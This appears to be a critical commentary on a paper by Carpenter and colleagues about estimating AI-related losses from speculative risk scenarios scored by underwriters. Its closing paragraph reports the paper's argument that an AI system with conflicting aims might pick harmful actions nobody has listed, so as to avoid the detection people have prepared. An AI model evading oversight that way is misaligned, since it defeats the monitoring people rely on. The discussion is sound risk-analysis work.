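An analyst who doesn't write stories may still pick up some of the imagined risk by chance. If she picks up a fifth of it, her estimate is $64 million, which is $56 million too low. Carpenter and colleagues prove that such an analyst always underestimates the loss compared with the full procedure, but this follows from their setup, in which stories describe only losses and each new one can only add to the total. The model also leaves out the benefits of AI, so it can't show whether unlisted effects are bad on balance.

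The estimates for the stories never get what the paper calls a "reality check". If the underwriters gave the second story a chance of 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the total would rise from $120 million to $570 million. The paper treats these errors as cancelling out on average, which would make the total less precise but not biased. The history of expert forecasts gives little reason to expect the errors to cancel out.

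To guard against exaggeration, the authors separate the storytellers from the underwriters, who can judge a frightening story to be almost impossible. In their model, this works if the underwriters become more sceptical as the stories become more extreme. If the underwriters are as anxious as the storytellers, the procedure can make the estimate worse than if nobody had speculated. The authors also warn that a government shouldn't impose the strictest rules just because someone has written a story in which the world ends.

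A precise story helps an underwriter work out the damage, but every added detail makes that exact story less likely. The chance of a bomb at that street corner at that hour is practically zero, so the underwriter has to estimate the chance of similar bombs. She then has to decide which bombs are similar enough to include, and if two stories overlap, she could count the same danger twice.

Storytellers may also keep inventing events that resemble the ones they already know. Carpenter and colleagues recommend varied teams but accept that some events will stay unimagined, and they don't estimate how many. They also note that people who have speculated for a long time may overconfidently assume that little remains. The Good–Turing estimator could roughly measure how incomplete a list of imagined events is, but not how likely the missing events are to happen. If separate teams made 40 proposals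 and 10 of them described a danger that nobody else had proposed, the next proposal would have about a 25% chance of describing a new one.

Publishing the stories could change which dangers are most likely. Terrorists can read them, and so could an AI system whose aims conflict with people's. The paper suggests that such a system may prefer harmful actions that nobody has imagined, because people are prepared to detect the others. The paper therefore recommends keeping some of the stories secret. An intelligent opponent, unlike a house fire, might avoid the dangers that people have listed, and the unlisted ones would then be more likely than the record of past accidents suggests.
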